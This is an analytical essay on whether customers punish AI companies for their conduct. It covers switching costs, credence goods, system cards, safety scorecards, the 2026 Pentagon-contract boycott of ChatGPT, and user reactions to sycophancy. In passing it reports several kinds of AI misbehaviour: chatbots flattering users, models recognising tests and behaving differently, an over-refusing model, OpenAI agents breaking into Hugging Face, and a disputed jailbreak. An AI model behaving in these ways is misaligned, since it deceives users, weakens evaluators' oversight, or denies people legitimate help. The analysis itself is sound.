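Losing access to all chatbots would not be a disaster for the typical user. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) used online choice experiments to estimate how much money US adults would need to give up chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the median was $11.40, up from $3.40 the previous July, and the average was $124.50. People should need less than that to give up one chatbot while the others remain available, apart from the trouble of moving. The gap between the median and the average suggests that a minority depend heavily on these tools, and these people probably have the most to move.

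Customers who switch assistants have to move things such as saved conversations, files and routines, as Nordqvist points out. A growing part of this is memory, the notes an assistant keeps about a user so that she doesn't have to explain her job or preferences every time. OpenAI lets users download their chat history, but that doesn't make a new assistant behave like the old one. A determined user can ask the old assistant to write out what it has stored about her and paste that into the new one. She still loses whatever the summary leaves out, and she loses more the longer she has used the old assistant.

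Bundling an assistant with other products makes leaving harder, even for customers who can export their data. Early in 2026 Google began to connect Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) discusses this as a possible way to keep customers. A rival assistant may answer questions just as well but lack details such as when a customer's flight leaves. Gemini also comes built into Android phones, which Huang credits for part of its growth. Yet Google had the lowest retention of the four companies in the card data, so bundling hasn't yet made people keep paying, though it may well keep them using the free version.

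At work, the person who uses an AI assistant often cannot cancel it. An employer that wants to change supplier has to repeat its security checks, set up new administrative controls and retrain staff. The employer's choice also extends to personal use. PYMNTS's *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose* reports that 78 per cent of people whose employer provides an AI tool also use it for personal tasks.

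Habit is harder to measure. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 people, recruited mostly from technology forums. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about the assistants they used, 82.4 per cent used at least two. Even in this group, people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor. That could be habit, or people who liked their first assistant may have had no reason to look for another. Most consumers still default to ChatGPT when they have a choice, according to Morning Consult's *The Dynamics Shaping the Consumer AI Category in 2026*. Subscriptions also add some inertia, since they renew unless the customer cancels.

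### Who could leave over a company's conduct

Paying consumers can leave easily, and they do. Their departures hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic, because consumer subscriptions brought in about 60 per cent of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026 but only about 20 per cent of Anthropic's. Free users can leave just as easily, and many already use a second assistant, but the company loses no subscription fee when they leave. However, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, so it now earns some money directly from users' attention.

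Developers who pay by the token can move within days if their software isn't built around one company's model. They can also move only part of their work, for example by sending a tenth of their requests elsewhere. Large organizations with company-wide licences are probably the slowest to leave. Lisa cites a survey in which the typical business-software company kept 91 per cent of its existing revenue from one year to the next. That figure covers software in general and measures revenue, so it isn't directly comparable with the subscriber figures. But retention for an AI licence tied into a firm's documents and email is likely to be closer to that of other office software than to that of a $20 chatbot plan.

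Customers who can easily leave a company may still be unwilling to leave over its behaviour. The earlier calculation, in which a company lost 2 per cent of its customers over misconduct, assumed that only half of all customers could switch without much trouble. If all of them could, the company would lose 4 per cent. It would lose more than that only if more customers found out about the misconduct or cared about it.

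Such a loss would also be hard to notice. If 55 of every hundred new subscribers leave within a year, a company can't easily tell that two of them left because of a contract it signed or a test it skipped. Card records do show that subscribers move when a stronger model comes out, and a company that has lost a few customers over its conduct can win back at least as many with its next release.

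## What can customers see of an AI company's conduct?

So far, the chance that customers discover carelessness has been an assumed number. In the example, the firm charging $20 stayed careful only if that chance was above about 5.6 per cent a year. For a real AI company, the chance depends on what customers can see, and some qualities of the product are much easier to see than others.

### Search, experience and credence goods

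In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods (such as clothes), which buyers can inspect before they pay, from experience goods (such as wine), which they have to try. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two ways economists use the term "credence good." In the first, the customer doesn't know what she needs. A car owner can tell that the garage fixed her car, but not whether it needed all the new parts she paid for. In the second, the customer knows what she wants but never learns whether she got it, as when she buys tuna labeled as caught without harming dolphins. AI products are mostly of the second kind. A customer who wants a chatbot from a developer that tests thoroughly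 can use one for years without finding out whether its developer does.

| Quality of the AI product | Kind of good | How a customer learns about it |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription price, speed | Search | The price list and a few minutes on the free version |
| Usefulness on her own tasks | Experience | Some days or weeks of work |
| Truthfulness on unfamiliar questions | Mostly credence | Checking the answers elsewhere |
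| Security of her stored conversations | Credence | A breach, perhaps years later |
| Safeguards against misuse | Credence | News of harm to other people |
| Risk of catastrophe | Credence | Possibly not until it happens |

What customers can see of an AI company's conduct depends partly on who they are. A programmer who runs code a model has written soon learns whether it works, though not whether it contains a security hole. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together doesn't know enough to judge the answer herself. Suppose one assistant gets 2 in every 100 such answers wrong and another gets 6 wrong, and she checks five answers a year with a pharmacist. Over a year, she has a 90 per cent chance of finding no mistakes with the better assistant and a 73 per cent chance with the worse one, so she will probably think well of whichever she uses.

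Customers can't always judge even the price before they buy. Developers who pay by the token can't easily verify the number of tokens on the bill, so *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) treats what they buy as a credence good, one that buyers can't fully evaluate even after purchase. The paper argues that providers have a significant incentive to overcharge, and notes that many newer providers are small companies with less reputation to lose.

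Dulleck and colleagues tested how well markets for credence goods work in a laboratory experiment with 936 people. Sellers knew whether a buyer needed a cheap or an expensive treatment, and buyers didn't. Letting buyers recognize sellers they had dealt with before made little difference. Letting them choose among sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers still often supplied a treatment that was not good enough. A rule obliging sellers to supply a sufficient treatment helped most. The same paper describes earlier experiments on experience goods, in which reputation improved the outcome and competition improved it further.

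The theory that firms take care to protect their reputations works best where customers find out what they bought. But the buyers in the credence experiment knew only how sellers had treated them personally, while AI customers can read a good deal about how companies have treated others.

### What the companies publish

Leading developers usually publish a system card or model card with each new model, describing how they trained it, which tests they ran and what risks they found. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviews 100 such cards. Technical categories appeared in more than 90 per cent of them, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. The best-known companies did better. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety section, which included attempts by several outside organizations to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 described the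 system as a whole in the most detail.

A customer may learn from a card that a company ran a test but not learn enough to judge the result. *EvalCards* (2025) gives the example of Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, whose release announcement mentioned a review by an internal safety committee but not what the committee found or which benchmarks it used. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), few companies update their cards with failures that occur after release, and most cards omit details of the surrounding software, such as who can log in and how long the company keeps records.

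Several companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. A framework should be easier to enforce than a system card, because it is a promise and customers can notice when a company breaks it. But the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. The frameworks also sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides, which makes it hard for customers to tell whether a company has broken its promise.

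Outside testers can check some of what a company reports. In one case described in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of an Anthropic model, and outside organizations sent Anthropic summaries of their findings to compare with its own. But testers need the company's permission, and only some companies give it before release, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The index also shows that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Overlap inflates scores because the model has already seen the questions.

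### Two scorecards

Few customers will read system cards, and scorecards are meant to save them from having to. Wan and colleagues' index gives 13 companies a score out of 100 for how much they disclose about the resources behind their main model, the model itself and its use after release. The average score rose from 37 in the first edition in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. That year IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four others averaged 36.

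Scores fell partly because the marking became stricter. The researchers replaced some indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several others harder to meet. But companies also cooperated less. Only 30 per cent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent the year before, and some stopped publishing facts they had disclosed earlier. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company could earn points for disclosing that it did very little testing.

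The Future of Life Institute tries to grade the conduct itself. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to June 3. The table shows some of their grades and each company's group in the transparency index. "Existential safety" covers plans for keeping control of much more capable AI.

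| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing | Transparency index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ | B+ | Middle |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B− | Middle |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D | B− | Middle |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F | D+ | Middle |
| Z.ai | D− | F | F | D | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | F | D | Middle |
| xAI | F | D− | F | D | Bottom |
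| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D− | Middle |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D− | Bottom |

These grades are the judgments of a small panel whose members each decided how to weight the indicators. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. The panel includes critics of the industry, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which may make the grades harsher, though harsher grading alone wouldn't change the order of the companies. The trade publication eWeek, in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), warns that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. Buyers also can't easily combine the two scorecards, since IBM, the most transparent company, doesn't appear in the safety index.

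The Institute hopes that making companies' practices visible and comparable will put pressure on their reputations. There is little sign so far that this pressure comes from customers. Wan and colleagues list only press coverage and policy as uses of the transparency index, including the European Union's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. Nemko Digital, a certification firm, advises corporate buyers in *Transparency Divergence in AI* to use the index to draw up shortlists, but this isn't evidence that any have done so. No buyer seems to have said publicly that it chose or dropped a developer because of either scorecard.

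At least one large customer, the US government, asks for system cards or similar documents. Since December 2025, its policy has required agencies that buy language models to request model, system or data cards covering training, known risks and test scores, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter* (2026) passed the policy on to the department's purchasing staff in May. The policy's aim, however, is to keep out models with an ideological slant. According to GovExec (2025), agencies must get enough information to judge that, but should avoid making vendors hand over sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An agency could therefore comply fully and learn little about the risk of catastrophe.

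### What users notice for themselves

Most customers judge AI companies without reading any of this. Zou (2026), who works for the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Zou recruited them through an online panel and weighted their answers to resemble the population of AI users. Among respondents who ranked both assistants in a pair for trust, 59 per cent put Claude above ChatGPT, 66 per cent put Claude above Gemini, and 60 per cent put ChatGPT above Gemini.

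The order was different among people who had heard of an assistant but didn't use it. Of these non-users, 60 per cent ranked Gemini among their three most trusted assistants, 54 per cent ChatGPT and 41 per cent Claude. Among Claude's users the figure was 76 per cent, 35 points higher than among non-users. The gap for ChatGPT was 24 points.

Zou takes this to mean that smaller companies earn trust through use, while OpenAI and Google already have it through their names. As Zou acknowledges, the survey can't rule out that people who already trusted Claude more were more likely to try it. Using an assistant shows a customer whether its answers are helpful and its manner agreeable, and she may extend that good opinion to things she has never seen, such as how the company stores her data. A company could earn this kind of trust by improving only its product.

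Privacy is a useful test because companies publish policies on it. More than 80 per cent of Zou's respondents said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60 per cent didn't know whether their assistant trains on them. Only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou also counted how many of five protective measures each person had taken, such as deleting their history or using temporary chats. People who knew the training policy had taken 0.34 more measures on average, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more.

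Zou's conclusion that the obstacle is information, not indifference, is probably too strong. Someone at the top of the concern scale would have taken about 0.67 more measures than someone at the bottom, a larger difference than knowledge made. Knowledge may also result from acting, since a person who opens the settings to turn off training learns what the policy is. The model explains only 18 per cent of the variation.

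The same survey suggests what customers might do if they could see the policy before buying. Zou asked people to choose between invented plans that stated their price and data practices. On average, they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. These are answers to hypothetical questions, and people tend to overstate what they would pay. But $11.20 is more than half the price of a $20 subscription, and Zou's plans made a hidden practice as easy to compare as the price. A real customer would still have to take the company's word that nobody was reading. Chiu and Foote (2026), who interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots, found that many knew about the risks of sharing personal details with a company but felt uncertain or powerless about what it did with them.

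Sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users when that is not warranted, is a defect that appears in the responses customers read. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users recognized the flattery by its stock phrases. Others tested the model by proposing a bad business idea to see whether it would object, pretending to be somebody else, asking the same question with a different slant, or putting the question to a rival assistant. Most of these methods work only for users who already suspect a problem, and several require them to know the right answer.

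Not everyone who noticed the flattery objected to it. The researchers estimate that 9.5 per cent of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour and 10 per cent expressed positive ones. Some people described the constant validation as a comfort during trauma, illness or isolation. One user had kept working on a project because ChatGPT praised it, and lost all motivation on learning that the praise was meaningless. Some of the annoyed users moved to a rival, though many more seem to have written instructions telling ChatGPT to be more critical. The percentages are rough because they come from matching words against lists, and people who post on a forum about ChatGPT aren't typical users. Still, a company that looked only at the balance of opinion in this forum would find little reason to change.

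### Watching on everyone's behalf

The average customer may not need to see an AI company's conduct firsthand, just as airline passengers don't need to read maintenance logs. If journalists, researchers and expert buyers watch the companies, a single investigation can inform millions of people who would not have found it worth the effort to look. The Future of Life Institute's grades reached the general press within days, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Watchers can also warn large customers directly. A Lawfare article describes how a coalition of civil society groups told the White House budget office that buying xAI's Grok would breach the government's rule on neutral AI.

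Expert buyers may already be getting more information from their suppliers. The four companies in the transparency index that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the data, labour and computing behind their models. Business customers may insist on these disclosures, and whatever a company publishes for them is available to everyone. These companies, which include IBM and Writer, may instead have fewer secrets worth keeping than the developers of the most capable models.

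But watchers work largely from what companies choose to release, and even specialists with full access can miss the failures that matter most. Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 10,000 attempts. A tester who tries 1,000 times has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure, yet if users make ten million attempts a month, the safeguard will fail about a thousand times. Results also depend on how hard testers push. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" on a safety benchmark in normal use, but their defences weakened under deliberate attack. Some recent models also show signs of recognizing when they are being tested, so their good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Six large developers have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary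 commitments. These auditors may see more than the public does, but they will face the same difficulties.

The findings then have to reach customers, who seldom look for them. An older review for the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, found that shoppers rarely consult unbiased third parties. *Consumer information search and credence services*, a survey of 400 people, found that buyers of credence services don't search more widely than buyers of other services, although they have more reason to. Zou's figures fit this pattern: non-users trusted Gemini most, then ChatGPT, then Claude, the reverse of the order in which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded the three developers a month later. Public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes have a much wider audience, but the voters can judge only what they see in an answer.

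Experts who protect themselves don't always protect other people. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) cites a study of the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives did. The doctors' knowledge evidently spared their own families some surgery but didn't spare their patients. An AI developer gives most of its users the same model, so when an expert gets a flaw fixed, it is fixed for all of them. Contract terms don't spread this way. A bank can negotiate a promise that the developer won't train on its data without changing the policy for ordinary subscribers. Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* advises business buyers to tighten their own purchasing and contract standards instead of deferring to the Institute. That is sensible for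 businesses, but it doesn't help someone on a $20 plan.

Watchdogs probably help most when a company's conduct is simple enough to describe in a headline. Customers can hear about a military contract the day a developer signs it and understand roughly what it means. But if a developer halves the time it spends testing a model, outsiders may never know unless an employee tells them, and even customers who found out would struggle to say how much worse off they were.

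## Have users punished AI companies for their conduct?

In late February 2026, Anthropic lost its work for the Pentagon after refusing to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours, and by the next day people were deleting ChatGPT. This was a good opportunity for users to punish an AI company for its conduct, because the two companies sell similar products and OpenAI had just accepted what Anthropic refused.

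### The dispute and the deal

Claude was already widely used in the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, but Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive explained why on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He pointed out that the government can legally buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, might prove necessary one day, but that current models were too unreliable to run them.

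The Pentagon said it would buy only from companies that accepted "any lawful use". According to Amodei, it threatened to drop Anthropic, use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply, and label it a supply chain risk, a designation the government had never given an American company. Amodei refused. Anthropic lost its contract the next day (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026), and OpenAI made its announcement that evening. Fortune (2026) valued Anthropic's contract at up to $200 million.

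OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two red lines and had a third, against using AI for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allowed the military to use the models for all lawful purposes. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control, and barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information only to the extent that existing law did.

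OpenAI argued that its technical arrangements offered more protection than contract terms alone. It would run the models only in the cloud, so they couldn't operate inside a drone, keep its own safeguards on, and involve its own security-cleared staff. Customers could read the contract language, but they had to trust OpenAI about the other arrangements.

### The weekend of the boycott

Most accounts of the boycott rely on Sensor Tower's figures. Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent from the day before on Saturday, February 28, compared with an average daily change of 9 per cent over the previous 30 days. One-star reviews rose 775 per cent the same day. Claude, which had ranked 124th in Apple's US App Store a month earlier, reached first place.

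These percentages compare one day's deletions with the previous day's, so they don't measure the share of users who left. If an app had 10 million users and 10,000 deleted it on an ordinary day, a 295 per cent rise would bring deletions to 39,500, or 0.4 per cent of users. Lee found that ChatGPT's uninstalls from Saturday to Tuesday averaged three times their usual level. At that rate, the hypothetical app would lose 80,000 more users than normal over the four days, or 0.8 per cent. Over a month it would lose an extra 6 per cent, though some of those people would reinstall it.

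The usual 9 per cent daily change in uninstalls can't mean steady growth, because uninstalls that grew 9 per cent every day would be 13 times as high after a month. An average of daily changes can be positive even when there is no overall growth. If uninstalls alternate between 100 and 150 a day, they rise by 50 per cent and then fall by 33, so the average change is about 8 per cent.

The one-star reviews show that a large percentage change can represent few people. Lee gives one count, just over 5,000 on Monday, March 2, and readers can calculate the counts for the other days from the reported changes.

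| Day | Change from the day before | One-star reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, February 27 | not given | about 50 |
| Saturday, February 28 | +775% | about 430 |
| Sunday, March 1 | +100% | about 860 |
| Monday, March 2 | +480% | just over 5,000 |

The 775 per cent surge therefore amounted to fewer than 400 extra reviews. Monday's increase was smaller in percentage terms but added about ten times as many reviews.

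Active use of ChatGPT barely changed. US daily users fell 13 per cent on Saturday, probably in part because use usually dips at weekends, and the total was soon only 2 per cent below the previous week's. The marketing researcher Daniel McCarthy, quoted in Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026), described OpenAI's active users as "basically flat" in the immediate aftermath, while Anthropic's rose sharply. Anthropic's could rise sharply without much change in OpenAI's because ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If one ChatGPT user in a hundred had started using Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60 per cent.

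The QuitGPT campaign claimed a larger effect, with more than 1.5 million people taking action, according to Euronews (2026). That total combined people who cancelled a subscription with people who shared a message or signed up on the campaign's website. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI had just announced 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers. The 1.5 million would be 0.2 per cent of weekly users, or 3 per cent of subscribers if all of them had been paying.

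OpenAI would have lost as much revenue as the $200 million contract could bring in if about 830,000 people, or 1.7 per cent of its subscribers, had cancelled $20-a-month plans and stayed away for a year. That is slightly more than half of QuitGPT's 1.5 million, but nobody outside the company knows how many of them cancelled.

### What OpenAI changed

By Monday OpenAI had agreed on new wording with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company shouldn't have rushed out its announcement on Friday and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new text bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and specifies that this includes deliberate tracking with personal data the government has bought. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains that the original contract mentioned only private information, so it would not have covered location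 records, browsing histories and financial data from brokers, the gap Amodei had described four days earlier. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement.

The new wording is still open to dispute. "Intentionally" and "deliberate" may not cover surveillance that is a by-product of something else, and the clause still refers to existing law, which the original worry was that it permits too much. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's muddled explanations that week raised more questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted. The additions dealt only with surveillance and left the language on weapons unchanged. When Axios published its report, neither side had formally signed the amendment.

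OpenAI kept the contract and probably gave up little by making the concession. The Pentagon insisted that it had never intended to spy on Americans, so it could accept a clause ruling that out.

It is hard to say how much of the change was due to customers. OpenAI's employees publicly questioned the deal, as The Decoder notes, and a company competing for scarce researchers has good reason to listen to them. Altman also tried to answer thousands of questions about civil liberties on X. OpenAI changed the contract three days after announcing it, when it could hardly have known how many subscribers would leave. In Hirschman's terms, it responded to voice, although the deletions made the complaints harder to ignore.

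### How long the shift lasted

Huang reports that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to March 5, and that ChatGPT has led every day since, though by a smaller margin than before. US uninstalls of ChatGPT stayed high for longer, peaking in the week of March 9 to 15 at about three times the app's average.

Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports later Sensor Tower figures showing that uninstalls were 413 per cent higher than a year earlier in March and 132 per cent higher in April. But ChatGPT also had many more users than a year earlier. If its user base had grown by about 62 per cent, as monthly users had by May, each user was roughly three times as likely to delete the app in March as a year before, but only about 40 per cent more likely in April, so most of the surge was over within two months.

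Paying subscribers seem to have been fairly loyal. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* uses emailed receipts to follow 40,857 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of December 2025. At the end of June, 80.4 per cent were still paying for ChatGPT. That is a loss of about 3.6 per cent a month, and the boycott can explain only part of it. YipitData may have missed some cancellations, which would make the subscribers look more loyal than they were.

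A smaller group of 2,439 people had been paying for both services. Six months later, 72.5 per cent of them still paid for ChatGPT. About a quarter had kept only Claude, and 5 per cent had kept only ChatGPT. These customers could drop ChatGPT without looking for a replacement, so a boycott should show up first among them. But their receipts don't show why some dropped it, and many of those who did may just have decided that Claude was better.

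### What else was happening

Claude was growing quickly before the dispute became public. Anthropic ran a Super Bowl ad campaign that drew attention to OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and Claude entered the App Store's top ten on February 13, two weeks before the Pentagon deal. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* dates the steepest rise in new subscribers to late January through February, and credits product launches and viral marketing as well as the dispute. Anthropic had also recently released a feature for importing memories from other assistants, which made switching easier just when people had a reason to switch. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly 13 times as much on advertising as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent about nine times as much.

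ChatGPT's market share had also started falling earlier. Apptopia, another company that tracks mobile apps, measures each chatbot's share of US daily users. The April edition of its *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) shows ChatGPT falling to 38.7 per cent in March, its fourth monthly fall in a row, from almost 52 per cent six months before. Gemini held steady at about 25 per cent that month, so it doesn't explain ChatGPT's fall. Over the longer period, though, Gemini took share from ChatGPT as it grew in Europe, Japan and elsewhere.

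Claude's share rose from about 4 to 10 per cent in March, and other apps lost far fewer users than Claude gained. If the seven apps Apptopia tracks had 1,000 daily users in February, 40 of them used Claude. The market grew by 5 per cent, so in March there were 1,050 users, of whom about 105 used Claude. Claude had gained 65 users and the other six apps together had lost 15. As with Sensor Tower's totals, some of that growth was probably people who added Claude and kept ChatGPT.

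The June edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) concludes that Claude was not taking mobile users from ChatGPT, because the share of Claude's users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3 per cent in January to 65.8 per cent in May. Mass switching should have lowered that share. But Claude's US daily users grew twelvefold over the same period. If the percentages apply to daily users, the number of people using Claude without ChatGPT still grew about tenfold, and some of them must have been former ChatGPT users. ChatGPT's US daily users fell by 12 per cent over the same months.

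People began deleting ChatGPT in unusual numbers the day after OpenAI signed a military contract. The dispute very probably caused most of that surge, which advertising and new features don't explain. Advertising and new features can explain why people installed Claude in February, and it is much less certain how much the dispute contributed to Claude's growth over the spring.

### What Anthropic gained and lost

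Customers responded after Anthropic turned the Pentagon down, so they were selecting the company rather than disciplining it. Giving up a large contract over two clauses is better evidence of a company's character than publishing a list of principles, because the refusal costs the company money. Outsiders still can't rule out that Anthropic expected some reward.

Users rewarded Anthropic considerably. Fortune (2026) reported on March 6 that, by Anthropic's count, more than a million people had signed up for Claude each day that week. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) cites card data from about 28 million US consumers, in which the number of paying Claude customers and the revenue from them both grew by roughly 75 per cent between January and mid-May. Consumer subscriptions brought in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue at the beginning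 of the year, so growth on that scale would add about 15 per cent to its total revenue. Some of the growth would have come without the dispute.

The government punished the same conduct. In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company lost large partnerships with defence contractors. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, though as a litigant it has reason to stress the damage. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law and blocked a government-wide ban on the company. The judge found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. But on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought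 it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a restricted model might fail during a military operation. Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Another AI company deciding whether to refuse such a demand would have to weigh a surge of $20 subscriptions against exclusion from an entire line of business. Anthropic could afford to refuse partly because most of its revenue came from other companies, many of which have no connection with the military.

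### Punishing caution

Users can also punish a company for being too careful. In June 2026 developers complained that Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, refused harmless requests, and some said they were moving to OpenAI. Complaints like these don't show how many customers left. The Next Web also reports that three days after Fable 5's launch the US government ordered Anthropic to shut it down, along with another model, over a disputed jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Developers who switched to OpenAI that month may therefore have left because of the refusals or because the model was no longer available.

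The Next Web suggests that this clash with the government, like the one in March, helped Anthropic with consumers. But the card data end in mid-May, before the shutdown. The article's figures for the weeks closer to the clash measure demand for online courses about Claude, and people can take a course without paying for the model.

Customers can punish excessive caution more easily than carelessness because they run into it themselves. Suppose a safeguard wrongly refuses one request in 200 and stops a truly dangerous one once in a million. A developer who sends 2,000 requests a day would see ten wrongful refusals every day and a justified one about every 500 days, and even the justified one would mostly benefit strangers. The wrongful refusals give him a clear reason to move to a rival, which he can do by changing a line of code. Anthropic could reduce them by making the safeguard more precise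 or by weakening it, and the developer would be equally pleased with either.

### Scandals without a boycott

The Pentagon deal was unusually well suited to a boycott. Anyone could understand it from a headline, and it involved a president whom many ChatGPT users opposed and who had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". Most importantly, a rival had refused the same customer the day before, so moving to Claude clearly expressed a view about the deal. A cancellation seldom shows why a customer left, but these users posted their reasons, along with guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude.

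In January 2026 people on the social network X caused an outcry by using xAI's Grok to make sexualized pictures of real people without their consent. Yet Apptopia found that Grok's share of US daily users rose from 8 per cent in September to 15.3 per cent in February. It slipped to 13.5 per cent in March, the month Claude's share more than doubled. These figures don't show a mass departure, though Grok might have grown faster without the scandal. Most of the people in the pictures weren't choosing a chatbot, and many of the angriest people had probably never used Grok, so they couldn't punish xAI by leaving.

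In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a more direct safety failure than the Pentagon contract, and it would be a good test of whether users punish such failures when there is no political side to take. But the app, card and receipt figures above all end by June 30, before the break-in. A weaker reaction than in March seems likely, because most ChatGPT users have nothing stored on Hugging Face and no rival had publicly refused to do the same thing.

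Lawsuits can penalize a company even when its users don't want to leave. Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, went bankrupt in October 2026 after families sued it over the deaths of minors. The young people most at risk from a companion are attached to it, so they are among the least likely to give it up. Their parents might want to punish the company, but often weren't its customers. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in late 2025, largely under pressure from parents, lawyers and regulators.

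The company's bankruptcy followed a lawsuit, but the lawsuit may not have caused it. A service with many free users and large computing bills can run out of money without any scandal. Customers would be the likelier cause if use collapsed before the legal costs arrived, and the courts would be the likelier cause if use held up while damages and legal fees mounted. If the company never came close to covering its costs, it might have failed without either.

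## Do users reward AI that flatters them?

The people who deleted ChatGPT in March 2026 were reacting to news about OpenAI. Ordinarily, users react to the answers they get, and developers see their approval in thumbs-up ratings, votes between two answers and return visits. Developers use some of these signals in training, so a model gradually produces more of what people like. This makes the model more accurate if people like accurate answers, but sycophantic if they like being told they are right.

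In 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported an early sign of this problem in preference data, the records of which answers people chose, which developers use in training. As Naveed and Fain (2026) summarize the finding in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people can favour a response that agrees with them even when it is no more truthful than the alternative.

Someone who picks the flattering answer today might still, over a year, stay with the assistant that gives her better advice. That depends largely on whether she finds out which advice was better. Political scientists have studied the same problem in elections.

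### Why an adviser who knows better might agree

In 1950 Earl Warren, the governor of California and later U.S. Chief Justice, proposed a law requiring every state employee to swear that they weren't a Communist. Only seven months earlier, he had denounced a similar oath for university teachers, according to an article for Stanford's business school (Snyder, 2011). His later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and probably wouldn't work. But he faced a difficult re-election, and polls showed that frightened voters wanted anti-Communist laws.

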